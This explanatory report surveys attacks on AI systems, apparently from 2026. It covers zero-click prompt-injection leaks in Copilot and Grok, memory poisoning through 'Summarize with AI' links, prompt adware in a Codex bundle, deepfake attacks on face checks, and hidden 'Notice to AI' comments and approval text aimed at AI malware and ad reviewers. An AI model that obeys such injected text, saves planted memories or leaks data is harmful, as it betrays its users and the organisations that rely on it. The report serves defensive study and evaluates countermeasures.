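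Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published on 3 December, describes three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, discovered them. In one, an email led Copilot to create a document containing a web address with confidential data in it. Microsoft's background software then opened the address when it processed the document, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. It could happen even after the employee had finished the chat, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out.

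Another of the three leaks used the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft intended that environment to have no outside network access, but the researchers found a way around this. In cases like these, only the provider can see what its servers opened, so a customer may have to ask the provider what data leaked.

### The same weakness in 2026

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, but researchers kept finding other ways to make Copilot leak data. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, in which one click on a crafted Microsoft link could expose emails and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at only 6.5 because the user had to click.

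Three more findings followed in August. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that put an attacker's request into Copilot as if the user had typed it. Varonis found this flaw in Copilot Personal, though some news reports placed it in the business version. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* covers hidden text in Word files that Copilot copied into new documents. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok was still leaking users' chats two months after xAI learned of the problem.

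| Finding | What set it off | What an attacker could do | Was it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | A click on a crafted link | Take emails, calendar entries and files | Yes, by mid-June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | A click on a crafted link | Take data from connected accounts | Yes, on 18 August 2026, eight months after the report |
| Hidden text in Word, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Drafting from an affected file | Alter the draft and spread to new files | Not fully: it still worked after two attempted fixes |
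| Encrypted instructions, Grok | Reading a prepared web page | Take chats and personal information | Not by 20 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An ordinary request that drew on the attacker's email | Take emails, documents and other files | Yes, between 17 September and 15 November 2026 |

These are all researchers' demonstrations. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in making the danger look large.

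ReLeak is the most direct test of whether Microsoft had fixed the underlying weakness or only EchoLeak. It showed that a stranger's email could still direct Copilot and that Microsoft's own services could still be used to send data out. Microsoft had improved its defences since EchoLeak, and Copilot refused a direct instruction in the email. But it obeyed when the researchers presented the same instruction as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. One of the new leaks also repeated the image trick with Bing in place of Teams. Bing was already on the list of permitted websites that Ravia published in 2025.

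### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Willison explains that these leaks can happen only when the assistant has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. Most defences weaken one of these three conditions or try to stop the model from obeying the attacker's text.

The simplest approach is for the developer to tag all text from outside the company as untrusted and tell the model never to follow instructions inside the tags. Reddy and Gujral recommend this but do not expect it to stop a zero-click leak by itself, though they did not test any of the defences they assessed. Ye and colleagues found that models can go by a text's style rather than its tag, which suggests why tagging may not be enough.

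A filter, separate from the model, reads each email or document first and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Some of the best recent results come from *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), which tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as agents working with simulated versions of 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. In one of the 215 scenarios, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the person in charge of the account. An attacker has written in the record that such summaries now go to a different address, and the agent sends the summary there.

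Without a filter, the attacks' success rate ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are upper limits because the researchers selected the scenarios using a weaker model and counted partial successes. They then trained a small filter on examples of such attacks. It reduced the success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on the three models they tried it with and blocked none of the real harmless content in their test.

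That is a large improvement, and the filter also worked on services and attacking models absent from its training data. But an attacker who has studied the filter is a harder test than an unfamiliar one. Dingeto and Leeney explain that the filter relies partly on recurring surface features, such as fake audit notes and official-sounding addresses, which an attacker could avoid. They have also released the filter publicly, so anyone can practise against it.

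Attackers who can adapt generally do much better, as human attackers did in the tests that Ye and colleagues cite. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers automated the process by having AI agents write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. Microsoft's filter failed even though it was part of a live product that the company had been defending for more than a year.

### Why no filter gives a guarantee

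The main difficulty is that harmful and harmless instructions can have the same wording. A note redirecting account summaries to a new address might be an attack or a genuine change of procedure. To tell which, the filter would have to determine who wrote the note and whether that person had the authority to make the change, and the text alone may not reveal either.

The text a filter checks may also differ from the text the model acts on. In the Grok attack, the instructions were encrypted when the filter checked the page, and Grok decrypted them later, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). The developer can update the filter to detect that trick, but attackers can always find another way to disguise or rephrase an instruction.

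Even a filter that rarely fails may not be enough, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each email independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. A filter cannot rule out a leak, but it still helps because it forces the attacker to make more attempts, which gives the company more chances to notice them.

### Limits outside the model

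Limits that hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions give stronger protection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines a broader set of attacks on agents and concludes that filtering prompts cannot block every route of attack. Matsuoka favours controls outside the model that determine what it may do, though he bases this on analysis rather than experiments.

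One such limit is on what the assistant reads. Reddy and Gujral suggest that it should answer from internal documents by default and use outside emails only when the user asks for them. EchoLeak would have failed under this rule, because a question about leave would not have brought up a stranger's email. A personnel department might lose little by this, but the pump company's procurement assistant has to read suppliers' bids. Tightening old sharing settings also helps, since Copilot cannot leak a file that the employee has no permission to open.

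The software can also limit where data goes. It can remove all outside links and images from answers, whatever notation the model uses, or allow only a short list of addresses. Teams and Bing showed that a service on the list may forward requests elsewhere, so the company that runs the assistant has to check each permitted service for this. It also has to apply the same rule to its own servers, because the browser's list has no effect on a background program that opens links in documents.

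The most thorough option is to separate privileges, so that the part of the system reading untrusted text cannot take actions. One model receives only the user's request and plans the steps. A second model reads the supplier's email but has no tools, and returns only the information the plan needs, such as a price. Ordinary software passes the price along and checks every action against the plan, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot add a new recipient or open a web address. The software can also ask the user to approve anything unusual, although people who get many requests may stop reading them.

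Clear limits in the user's own request can also provide some protection. In Dingeto and Leeney's tests, explicit restrictions such as "update only the description" kept the success rate of two types of attack at 2% or less on every model.

Separation protects confidentiality better than integrity. If the email contains a false price, the second model may return it unchanged, and the assistant will rank the supplier on the wrong figure without breaking any rule.

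## "Summarize with AI" buttons: planting recommendations in an assistant's memory

A sentence in an assistant's memory can keep influencing answers after the page or email it came from is gone, whereas the email in EchoLeak could influence Copilot only in conversations where Copilot retrieved it. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to plant sentences promoting themselves in assistants' memories, using website buttons and links that offered to summarise a page with AI. The report is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it does not show that any of them changed what a customer bought.

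### How a link can change what an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory consists of short notes that its software saves and adds to the model's input in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of writing these notes. In assistants such as ChatGPT, the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In other systems, a separate program extracts notes from the conversation. The software may add every note to the model's input or only those that seem relevant to the question.

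Most major assistants also accept a request inside a web address. When someone clicks such a link, the assistant opens with the request already filled in. A website can use this to offer a button that has the visitor's assistant summarise an article, which is convenient and harmless. In the links Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to cite it in future. Visitors could see the full address by hovering over the button, but the label mentioned only the summary.

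Unlike an indirect prompt injection, the planted request arrives as the user's own message, so software that tags outside text as untrusted has no basis for tagging it. The CoSnitch attack on Copilot used the same kind of link to take data.

### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic. They found that 31 companies had used 50 distinct prompts to try to plant promotional memories. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. Some news reports wrongly gave the number of companies as 50.

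All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. A financial blog wanted assistants to remember it as the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency, and a planning service wanted them to remember it as the universal platform for events. The most aggressive prompts put a whole sales pitch into memory, including a list of product features.

Many of these companies may not have written the prompts from scratch. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. Promoters of these tools describe them as a growth hack for search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting a site to appear higher in search results. Plugins can also add the buttons, so a marketing department can use them without knowing how AI memory works.

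It is hard to tell from this count how often users encounter these links, because Microsoft did not report how many AI links it reviewed in total or how many people clicked on the promotional ones. The true number of companies is probably higher than 31, since a review of email traffic would miss website buttons if nobody had emailed their links.

Microsoft's researchers did not measure how often an assistant saved the planted memory, or whether anyone bought anything because of it. Microsoft says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its article opens with an invented example in which a finance chief commits millions to a fictional cloud supplier on the advice of an assistant with a planted memory. Its accounts of a small business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency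 and a parent misled about a children's game are also hypothetical.

### How often planted memories work in experiments

A planted memory has an effect only if the assistant saves it, recalls it in a later conversation and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately in May 2026. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and asked six models to process the documents. They used one AI system to write the hidden text and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents and false memories. For comparison, they also tried a simpler method, putting the instruction inside a fake user review.

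The table shows their results for false memories about a user, such as preferences and beliefs, when the model itself selected what to save. The last column covers later conversations on a related topic with the planted memory in the model's input.

| Model | Saved after a fake review | Saved after the optimised text | Acted on when relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 99% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | nearly 100% | 54% |
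| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 89% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79% | 96% | 85% |

Wording strongly affected the two GPT models, which almost always ignored the fake review but almost always followed the optimised text. Success also depended on the software around the model. When a separate program took the notes, the optimised text succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest kinds of false memory to plant.

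Relevance mattered even more. The software brought up a planted memory in 90 to 95% of conversations on a related topic, but in 3 to 8% of unrelated ones. At the pump company, a planted note praising one valve maker would surface mainly when a buyer asked about valves. That makes it harder to notice, because a valve maker's name looks natural in an answer about valves. With all the steps combined, the models behaved as the attacker wanted in 41 to 74% of related conversations.

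Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on live websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This confirms that real products had the weakness, but the success rate is not typical because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

### Can a planted memory change a recommendation?

Seo, Choi and colleagues tested product recommendations in *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper prepared for a 2027 conference. They built a private social network from public Reddit discussions and posted comments favouring one of two competing brands. An agent summarised the discussions each day and saved some of the comments. The researchers then asked the agent which brand to buy.

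With the comments in memory, seven models recommended the favoured brand in 97 to 100% of answers, compared with 11 to 47% with a clean memory. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, the rate rose from 39 to 98%.

However, the attack required the user to install a skill (an add-on for the agent) written by the attacker. The skill recognised the attacker's comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording, saved them and filed them under the decisions they might influence. Without the saving and filing functions, DeepSeek V4 Flash recommended the favoured brand in 22% of answers, compared with 27% when there was no attack. On that model, posting comments did not increase recommendations of the brand unless the attacker also controlled what the agent saved.

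A separate test by Seo and colleagues suggests that genuine discussions saved in an agent's memory can influence its later answers. The agent summarised real Reddit threads, saved the summary and answered a question on the same topic. With an empty memory, an average of 45% of answers leaned towards the view the researchers were tracking. This rose to 55% when the summary covered all the comments and 73% when it covered only comments on one side. The test used just 30 threads in each of four categories, so the difference between 45% and 55% may be due to chance.

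Planted opinions had less effect when they contradicted something the model already knew. When the researchers planted support for well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, the model agreed in 28% of answers. When they replaced the famous names with made-up ones, it agreed in 63%. A small valve supplier is probably more like the made-up names, since a model is unlikely to know much about it.

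### How long the effect lasts

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single instruction, once, in something an agent read, such as a message or a file, and followed it through a series of ordinary office, travel and banking tasks. Their November study, *MemoryDojo*, which was partly by Microsoft researchers, tested five memory systems, mainly using the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

With plain wording, the agent followed the instruction in at least one later session in 15 to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers optimised the wording for each system, this rose to 30 to 71%. Four of the systems almost always stored the instruction in some form, so most of the difference came from which notes they later showed the model.

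In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded with four of the five systems. With Letta, the agent still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Yang and colleagues think this is because Letta keeps some notes in the model's input permanently.

A longer history offered some protection. When the memory already held around 50 ordinary conversations, the planted instruction competed with more stored material, and the agent followed it in at most 5% of later tasks. Letta's agent never followed it, but with a system called Memora the agent followed it at least once in 45% of runs. These results suggest that someone who has just started using an assistant is at greater risk than someone with a long history. The results measure history in sessions, which cannot easily be converted into weeks or months.

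Experiments like these can make an attack look more reliable than it would be in practice. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives the example of MINJA, an earlier memory attack that planted its records more than 95% of the time. Other researchers later pointed out that MINJA had been tested under idealised conditions. The researchers who ran the new experiments put their text in documents, messages and comments. They did not test the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found, so the success rate of a real company's button is still unknown.

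### Prompt adware in a coding agent

Check Point's *Prompt Adware*, published on 3 November 2026, named a related practice. Drimel of Check Point uses the term for lasting changes to an agent's trusted instructions that serve a commercial purpose or alter its behaviour. The example given is Haiou, the Codex bundle that advertises an AI gateway.

Haiou has been free on GitHub since 10 July 2026. By early November, 403 people had bookmarked it and 77 had made their own copies, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026). The number of installations could be higher or lower. Another free tool, Codex-X, includes Haiou, so some people may have received the advertisement without choosing Haiou.

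Check Point thinks the free bundle is probably meant to attract customers to the paid gateway. Codex is not officially available in mainland China, so people there may need a service like this to reach it. The researchers found no sign that the gateway itself is malicious.

An advertisement in an instruction file is more reliable than one in memory because the agent reads the file in every conversation, whereas the software has to select a saved memory as relevant. Someone who checked the agent's saved memories would also miss the advertisement. Haiou's advertisement is easy to spot, but Drimel warns that the same method could quietly steer technical advice. Check Point did not observe that.

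### Where marketing ends and attack begins

Microsoft calls the hidden prompts "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares them with SEO poisoning and adware. The prompts make a company more visible, as SEO poisoning does by manipulating search results. They also arrive without the user's informed consent, persist, and keep promoting the same brand, much like adware, which forces advertisements onto a user's device.

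The comparison with search is the less helpful of the two, because Microsoft's description of SEO poisoning covers both ordinary marketing and crime. The techniques it lists include links, citations and social media, which legitimate marketers use routinely, but its example is Gootloader, a malware operation. Search results are also public, so competitors can see a suspicious ranking and complain, and the search engine can correct it for everyone at once. A planted memory is stored in one person's account, where outsiders cannot see it.

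The companies could reasonably reply that they are only doing what advertisers have always done. They could make the same claims on their own websites, the visitor chose to click, and anyone can read the link and delete the memory afterwards. Some people who installed the buttons may have thought of them as just another SEO tool.

When a company calls itself a trusted source on its own website, readers and their assistants can recognise that the claim comes from the company. The hidden prompt makes the claim seem like a preference the user has expressed, and it affects conversations in which the user has no reason to think of the company. A button labelled "Summarise this page and make us your preferred source" would be marketing, because visitors could decide whether they wanted that, but they can't make that choice when the button offers only a summary.

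By that standard, the hidden prompts are cognitive infrastructure attacks because they are meant to corrupt later advice without the user's knowledge, though the harm from any one of them may be very small. Writing a clear product page in the hope that assistants will cite it is not such an attack. Fake comments like those in the social media experiment are deceptive even if no AI reads them, just as the false buyout messages about NEI Webworld were.

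### Checking what goes into memory

The simplest remedy is to let users see and delete what the assistant has saved. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists saved memories in its settings, where users can delete them individually or turn the feature off. Microsoft recommends deleting any that the user does not recognise. This works well for a saved sales pitch, which is easy to spot, but a short note calling a company a trusted source on pumps looks much like something a buyer at a pump company might have asked the assistant to save.

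Such a note would be easier to judge if the assistant recorded where each memory came from. TechRadar describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to store every memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user confirmed it and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" would raise the score, as would an unfamiliar supplier that suddenly appeared. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the software would hold the new one until the user confirmed it. Payment details and security contacts would get extra scrutiny wherever they came from.

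Confirmation would be particularly useful for pre-filled links. An assistant can tell that a request came from a web address, so it could ask the user before saving anything from it. The question would have to show the exact text to be saved and its source, because "Save this preference?" gives the user very little information.

Instructing the model to be careful is less reliable. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine instructions against saving memories from outside content. These instructions cut the original attack's success rate to about 6% or less on all six models. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence, its success rate rose to 65% on Kimi K2.6 and 15% on GPT-5.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still saved none of the false memories. The models also continued to save memories when a user asked directly, as users want. But a pre-filled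 link looks like a direct request from the user, so this defence might well let it through.

Filters have trouble with text that expresses an opinion but contains no instruction. In Seo and colleagues' tests, a filter based on a language model caught all 7,000 comments that told the agent to save something, but only 7 of the 7,000 that just praised or criticised their subject. The researchers then checked for bias at the point where the agent writes to its memory. This caught 82% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of neutral comments. It caught only 69% of the planted advertising, perhaps because a sincere recommendation and a planted one can read the same.

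A company can also look for signs that its staff have clicked on these links. Microsoft has published searches for its Defender security product that check emails, Teams messages and click records for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows whose assistant's memory to inspect, but not whether the assistant saved anything. A marketer could avoid the searches by using different words.

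Making memories expire automatically would limit how long a planted one can do damage if nobody finds it. Microsoft already suggests that users consider resetting the assistant's memory after clicking questionable links. Automatic expiry would be less trouble, but it would also delete preferences that users wanted to keep, so it makes most sense for memories they never confirmed.

Deletion and expiry both have to cover copies of a planted note. Yang and colleagues found that planted instructions spread in all five memory systems. An agent that acts on a planted note may record what it did, which creates a new note containing the same instruction. Deleting the original doesn't remove the copy, and if the copy has a new date, it will expire later than the original. The software would need to give each copy the source and date of the note it came from.

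## Deceiving automated checks: face verification, ad review and malware detection

Many organisations use a model to decide whether to open an account, run an advertisement or block a program. An attacker needs only one wrong decision from the model, and doesn't have to steal data, as in the EchoLeak attack, or leave anything in an assistant's memory. The best-known case is a Chinese tax fraud that began in 2018, in which criminals passed a face check using animated photographs of other people.

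### How a face check led to false invoices

The US research organisation MITRE lists the fraud in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that Shanghai prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, and announced the case in January 2021. The criminals bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market. They used an app to turn each photograph into a video in which the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth. Face checks ask for such movements to confirm that a live person is present.

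One suspect explained that they got the video into the check by using a special phone whose camera never started, so the system received the prepared video instead. Prompt Risk DB, which reproduces the ATLAS record, lists cheap customised phones, a modified version of Android and a virtual camera (software that other apps treat as a real camera).

The face comparison may have worked correctly, because the video did show the person whose identity the criminals had bought. The mistake was to assume that any video reaching the system came from a camera pointed at that person.

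The criminals made their money from invoices. A Chinese company needs an official invoice, called a fapiao, to claim a tax deduction for a business expense, and employees usually need one to be reimbursed. *Unlocking a Mystery of China Compliance* (Hwang, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) describes how fraudsters use fake identities to register shell companies, which do no real business, and then sell genuine invoices for sales that never took place. Buyers pay a fee and use the invoices to reduce their tax bills or claim false expenses. Forged invoices would be easier to produce, but anyone who receives one can now check it on a government website, so an invoice that passes has to come from a company that the tax system recognises.

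The usual figure for the fraud, $77 million, is probably far more than the criminals earned. MITRE (2023) describes it as losses, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the pair collected all of it. But according to the South China Morning Post, the prosecutors' figure was the value of the false invoices, 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The sellers would have received only their fees, and the state would have lost only the tax the buyers avoided.

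The tax evaded can be much smaller than the value of the false invoices. In a later case that involved no face check, invoices for 226 million yuan allegedly helped about 700 livestreamers evade 32 million yuan in income tax, or 14% of the invoices' value (Liang, 2025, *Media company accused of significant tax evasion*). The proportion in the Shanghai case could have been quite different, since it depends on which taxes the buyers were avoiding.

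*虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report, probably describes the same case, though it gives no names or sums. The suspects had also used the same trick to help other people get past face checks in payment, security and consumer apps. The authorities held them criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information.

### From prepared videos to live face-swapping

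The tax fraudsters had to prepare their videos in advance. Newer software replaces a person's face during a live session, so they can do whatever the check asks. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes one such tool, JINKUSU CAM, designed to defeat identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency platforms. Its developer sells such tools to other criminals, who therefore need less skill than Wu and Zhou did.

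Live face-swapping can still fail. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026) describes the arrest of a man in Spain who allegedly applied for electronic signature certificates 38 times, using about 30 identities. A brief lag in the video exposed his real face. He had also set up special lighting to imitate the security features on identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026). Neither report gives the number of certificates he obtained.

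The amounts stolen in individual cases vary widely. A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform, but he stole only 15,996 yuan (about $2,200). He was sentenced to four and a half years, according to OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). A Beijing woman lost 430,000 yuan within minutes in June 2021. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) reports that a caller posing as a police officer had persuaded her to move her savings into a new account, and that a face check was supposed to protect the transfer out of it.

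There is no good count of how often such attacks succeed. Interpol figures cited by Biometric Update show that deepfake incidents in Africa rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024 and then kept rising. The figures cover deepfake incidents in general, so they are only a rough guide to fraud against face checks.

The Shanghai government also replaced its identity check for company registration in January 2024, partly to stop people from registering companies in someone else's name, according to its notice *关于启用新版登记注册身份验证系统的通告* (2024). The new system still relies on methods such as face recognition, but people who cannot use the system may bring their identity documents in person. It does not cover the tax platform that Wu and Zhou deceived.

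Product testing has been slow to catch up with the method they used. Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* distinguishes a presentation attack, in which someone holds a photograph or mask to a real camera, from an injection attack, in which software feeds in a video that bypasses the camera. Injection attacks of this kind are unrelated to prompt injection. Each attack has its own test, and a product that passes one may fail the other. The European specification for testing defences against injection attacks came out only in late 2024, six years after the tax fraud began.

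In December 2025, MITRE ATLAS added a case in which testers from iProov, a face-verification company, passed a mobile identity check under a false identity by combining widely available face-swapping tools with a virtual camera (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*). They did this in a test environment, but the result suggests that the basic weakness still existed several years after the original fraud.

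### A small change that reverses a verdict

Evasion means shaping an input so that a model misjudges it, without changing the model. Researchers often use a narrower, mathematical definition. Let f be a model that gives a verdict on an input x, such as "accept" or "refuse". The attacker looks for a change d for which

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where d is smaller than some chosen limit.

The correct verdict must also stay the same. If a fraudster changes a false invoice so much that it becomes an honest one, the model is right to change its answer.

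Suppose the pump company screens invoices with a simple fraud score based on two features. The first, x₁, is the amount in thousands of dollars, and the second, x₂, is the percentage by which the price exceeds the usual one:

score = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

The company refuses any invoice that scores 5 or more. A fraudster submits a false invoice for $6,000, priced 4% above normal. It scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, so the company refuses it. He then reduces both features by 0.3, to $5,700 and 3.7% above normal. The new score is 0.6 × 5.7 + 0.4 × 3.7 = 4.9, so the company pays. The invoice is still false, and the change cost him $300.

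Here d is (−0.3, −0.3). He reduced both features because both have positive weights, so reducing either one lowers the score. The same approach works on larger models, which have many more features. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways of finding d. One of them, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the model's error, then moves each feature slightly in that direction.

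More features help the attacker because tiny changes add up. With the pump company's score, the fraudster has to lower each feature by more than 0.2 to get below 5. If the score had 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, he would need to lower each by only a little more than 0.002. An image has thousands of pixels, so an attacker may be able to reverse a verdict with changes too small for a person to see.

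A fraudster who knows the weights can calculate d directly. If he doesn't, he can submit slightly different invoices and see which ones the company pays. Foundjem and colleagues describe attackers doing this with models they can only query. The company can make such probing harder by limiting repeat submissions and keeping its scores secret, but honest suppliers will then find it harder to learn why the company refused an invoice.

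The tax fraud fits the broad definition of evasion better than the mathematical one. AVID classifies it as an adversarial example, which usually means an input altered by a small change d, but the criminals replaced the whole input. Training a face model on subtly altered images would have done little to stop them, because the model would still have received no information about whether the video came from a camera.

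### Comments addressed to an AI malware checker

With a language model, x is a piece of text and d is the wording that an attacker adds to it. In computer code, the attacker can put this wording in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. Adding a comment that says a malicious program is safe does not change what the program does, but a language model that checks the code reads the comment too. If the comment tells the model what verdict to give, the attack is also indirect prompt injection.

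In March 2026, during routine analysis, the internet company Cloudflare found people trying this on Workers, its service for running customers' scripts. One script contained thousands of repetitive comment lines headed "Notice to AI", in several languages. It belonged to a wave of scripts that used Workers to relay internet traffic, which Cloudflare was monitoring as abuse. Cloudflare's researchers then tested whether such comments could work.

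For Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), researchers took 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive and added different numbers of comments claiming that the code was safe. They then asked seven models for a verdict, making 18,400 calls in all. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but four were fast, cheap ones and three were flagship models.

An earlier round of tests, which used short code extracts with the comments in a block at the top, had suggested that the trick usually backfired. In the larger test, the researchers scattered the comments through whole scripts, and the results were more mixed. The weakest of the cheap models detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% after the researchers added 20 comments. With 1,000 comments, some models treated the repetition as suspicious. Another cheap model then flagged 91% of the scripts, and the detection rate of one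 flagship model, which small numbers of comments had barely affected, rose from 67% to 76%. A third cheap model detected fewer scripts with comments than without, however many the researchers added.

The averages across models also varied with the proportion of comments and the size of the file.

| Scripts | Share that the models flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| No added comments | 67.3% |
| Added comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
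| Added comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 kilobytes | Nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 megabytes, with or without added comments | 12–18% |

Cloudflare calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone", but file size may explain much of the difference. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly long, and the models did badly on long files anyway. In one size group, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points. The fall from 90% to 67% in the weakest model is better evidence that comments can deceive the models, because it compares the same scripts with and without comments.

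Long files hid malicious code more effectively. Attackers can bury a few malicious lines in a large library of ordinary code, and the models often missed them even when the whole file fitted into their input. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit at least one model's input limit, which may have removed the malicious part in some cases.

The language of the comments also affected detection. At 1,000 comments, one cheap model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the comments were in Russian, while Estonian comments made some models flag fewer. An honest programmer who writes comments in Russian might therefore face more false alarms. The study cannot show how many more, because it tested only malicious or abusive scripts, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

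Very large numbers of comments also caused two of the flagship models to sometimes return garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection by proportion of comments, so the 99% figure may be too high. A company that uses such a model has to decide what its software should do without a usable verdict. If the software lets the script run, an attacker can get a malicious script through by confusing the model, but if it blocks the script, honest customers will sometimes have to wait for someone to review it.

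### An advertisement with 24 hidden messages

Advertising platforms also use AI to check what customers submit. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page with hidden text addressed to an AI ad reviewer. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and linked to a shop that sold the glasses.

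The hidden text was written to look like new system instructions. It said that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and it repeated the word "approved". The page contained 24 attempts to get this message to the model. Some used invisible or off-screen text, and others put the message in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display. A few assembled it only after the page had loaded, when an early scan might already have finished. The author labelled the attempts by layer, which suggests that he was systematically trying different methods in case the reviewer's software removed some of them.

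There is no evidence that the attack worked. Unit 42 calls it a "bypass" in a heading, but its researchers know of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking system in use. Their finding shows that a scammer thought the attack was worth trying.

By hiding the same approval notice in 24 places, he may also have made the page easier to catch. An ordinary advertiser has little reason to do this, and simple software can look for text that a page contains but visitors cannot see. Such software would raise some false alarms, because websites hide text for legitimate reasons, such as in menus that open when clicked.

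### What a second check costs

The defences for assistants, such as filtering untrusted text and limiting what the model can do, help less when the model is a gatekeeper, because it has to read what the attacker submits and its verdict is what the attacker wants to change. Companies can clean the input before the model reads it. Cloudflare recommends removing comments from code, which is quick and defeats this trick. It also recommends replacing reassuring variable names with neutral ones and asking the model narrow questions, such as whether a script is a phishing page. Removing comments discards a useful clue, since large numbers of them revealed the attack, but ordinary software can count them first.

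A second check can catch what the first one misses, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose a bank receives applications from 10,000 genuine customers and 100 impostors. Its face check stops 90% of the impostors and wrongly refuses 2% of the genuine customers. The bank adds a check of the applicant's device, which stops 80% and wrongly refuses 1%. If the two checks err independently and the bank refuses anyone who fails either, the number of impostors who get through falls from 10 to 2, and the number of genuine customers refused rises from 200 to 298.

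The benefit depends heavily on that independence. If the ten impostors who beat the face check can also beat the device check, the bank may refuse up to 98 more genuine customers without stopping any more impostors. Two language models reading the same file could easily both fail on it, as Cloudflare's results for large files suggest. A better second check uses evidence that the attacker has not already faked.

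For a face check, that evidence might come from the phone. Haider, who works for the verification company Securely Verify, suggests looking for signs of a virtual camera, or for a location that doesn't match the identity document. An app can usually inspect the device more thoroughly than a web page, so a bank that wants this evidence may have to make customers install an app. Another method displays random shapes on the screen and looks for their reflections in the applicant's eyes. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher, presented it at an industry conference, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). A face-swapping tool would have to reproduce each reflection as the shapes changed. She said this makes an attack considerably harder, but the report gives no error rates.

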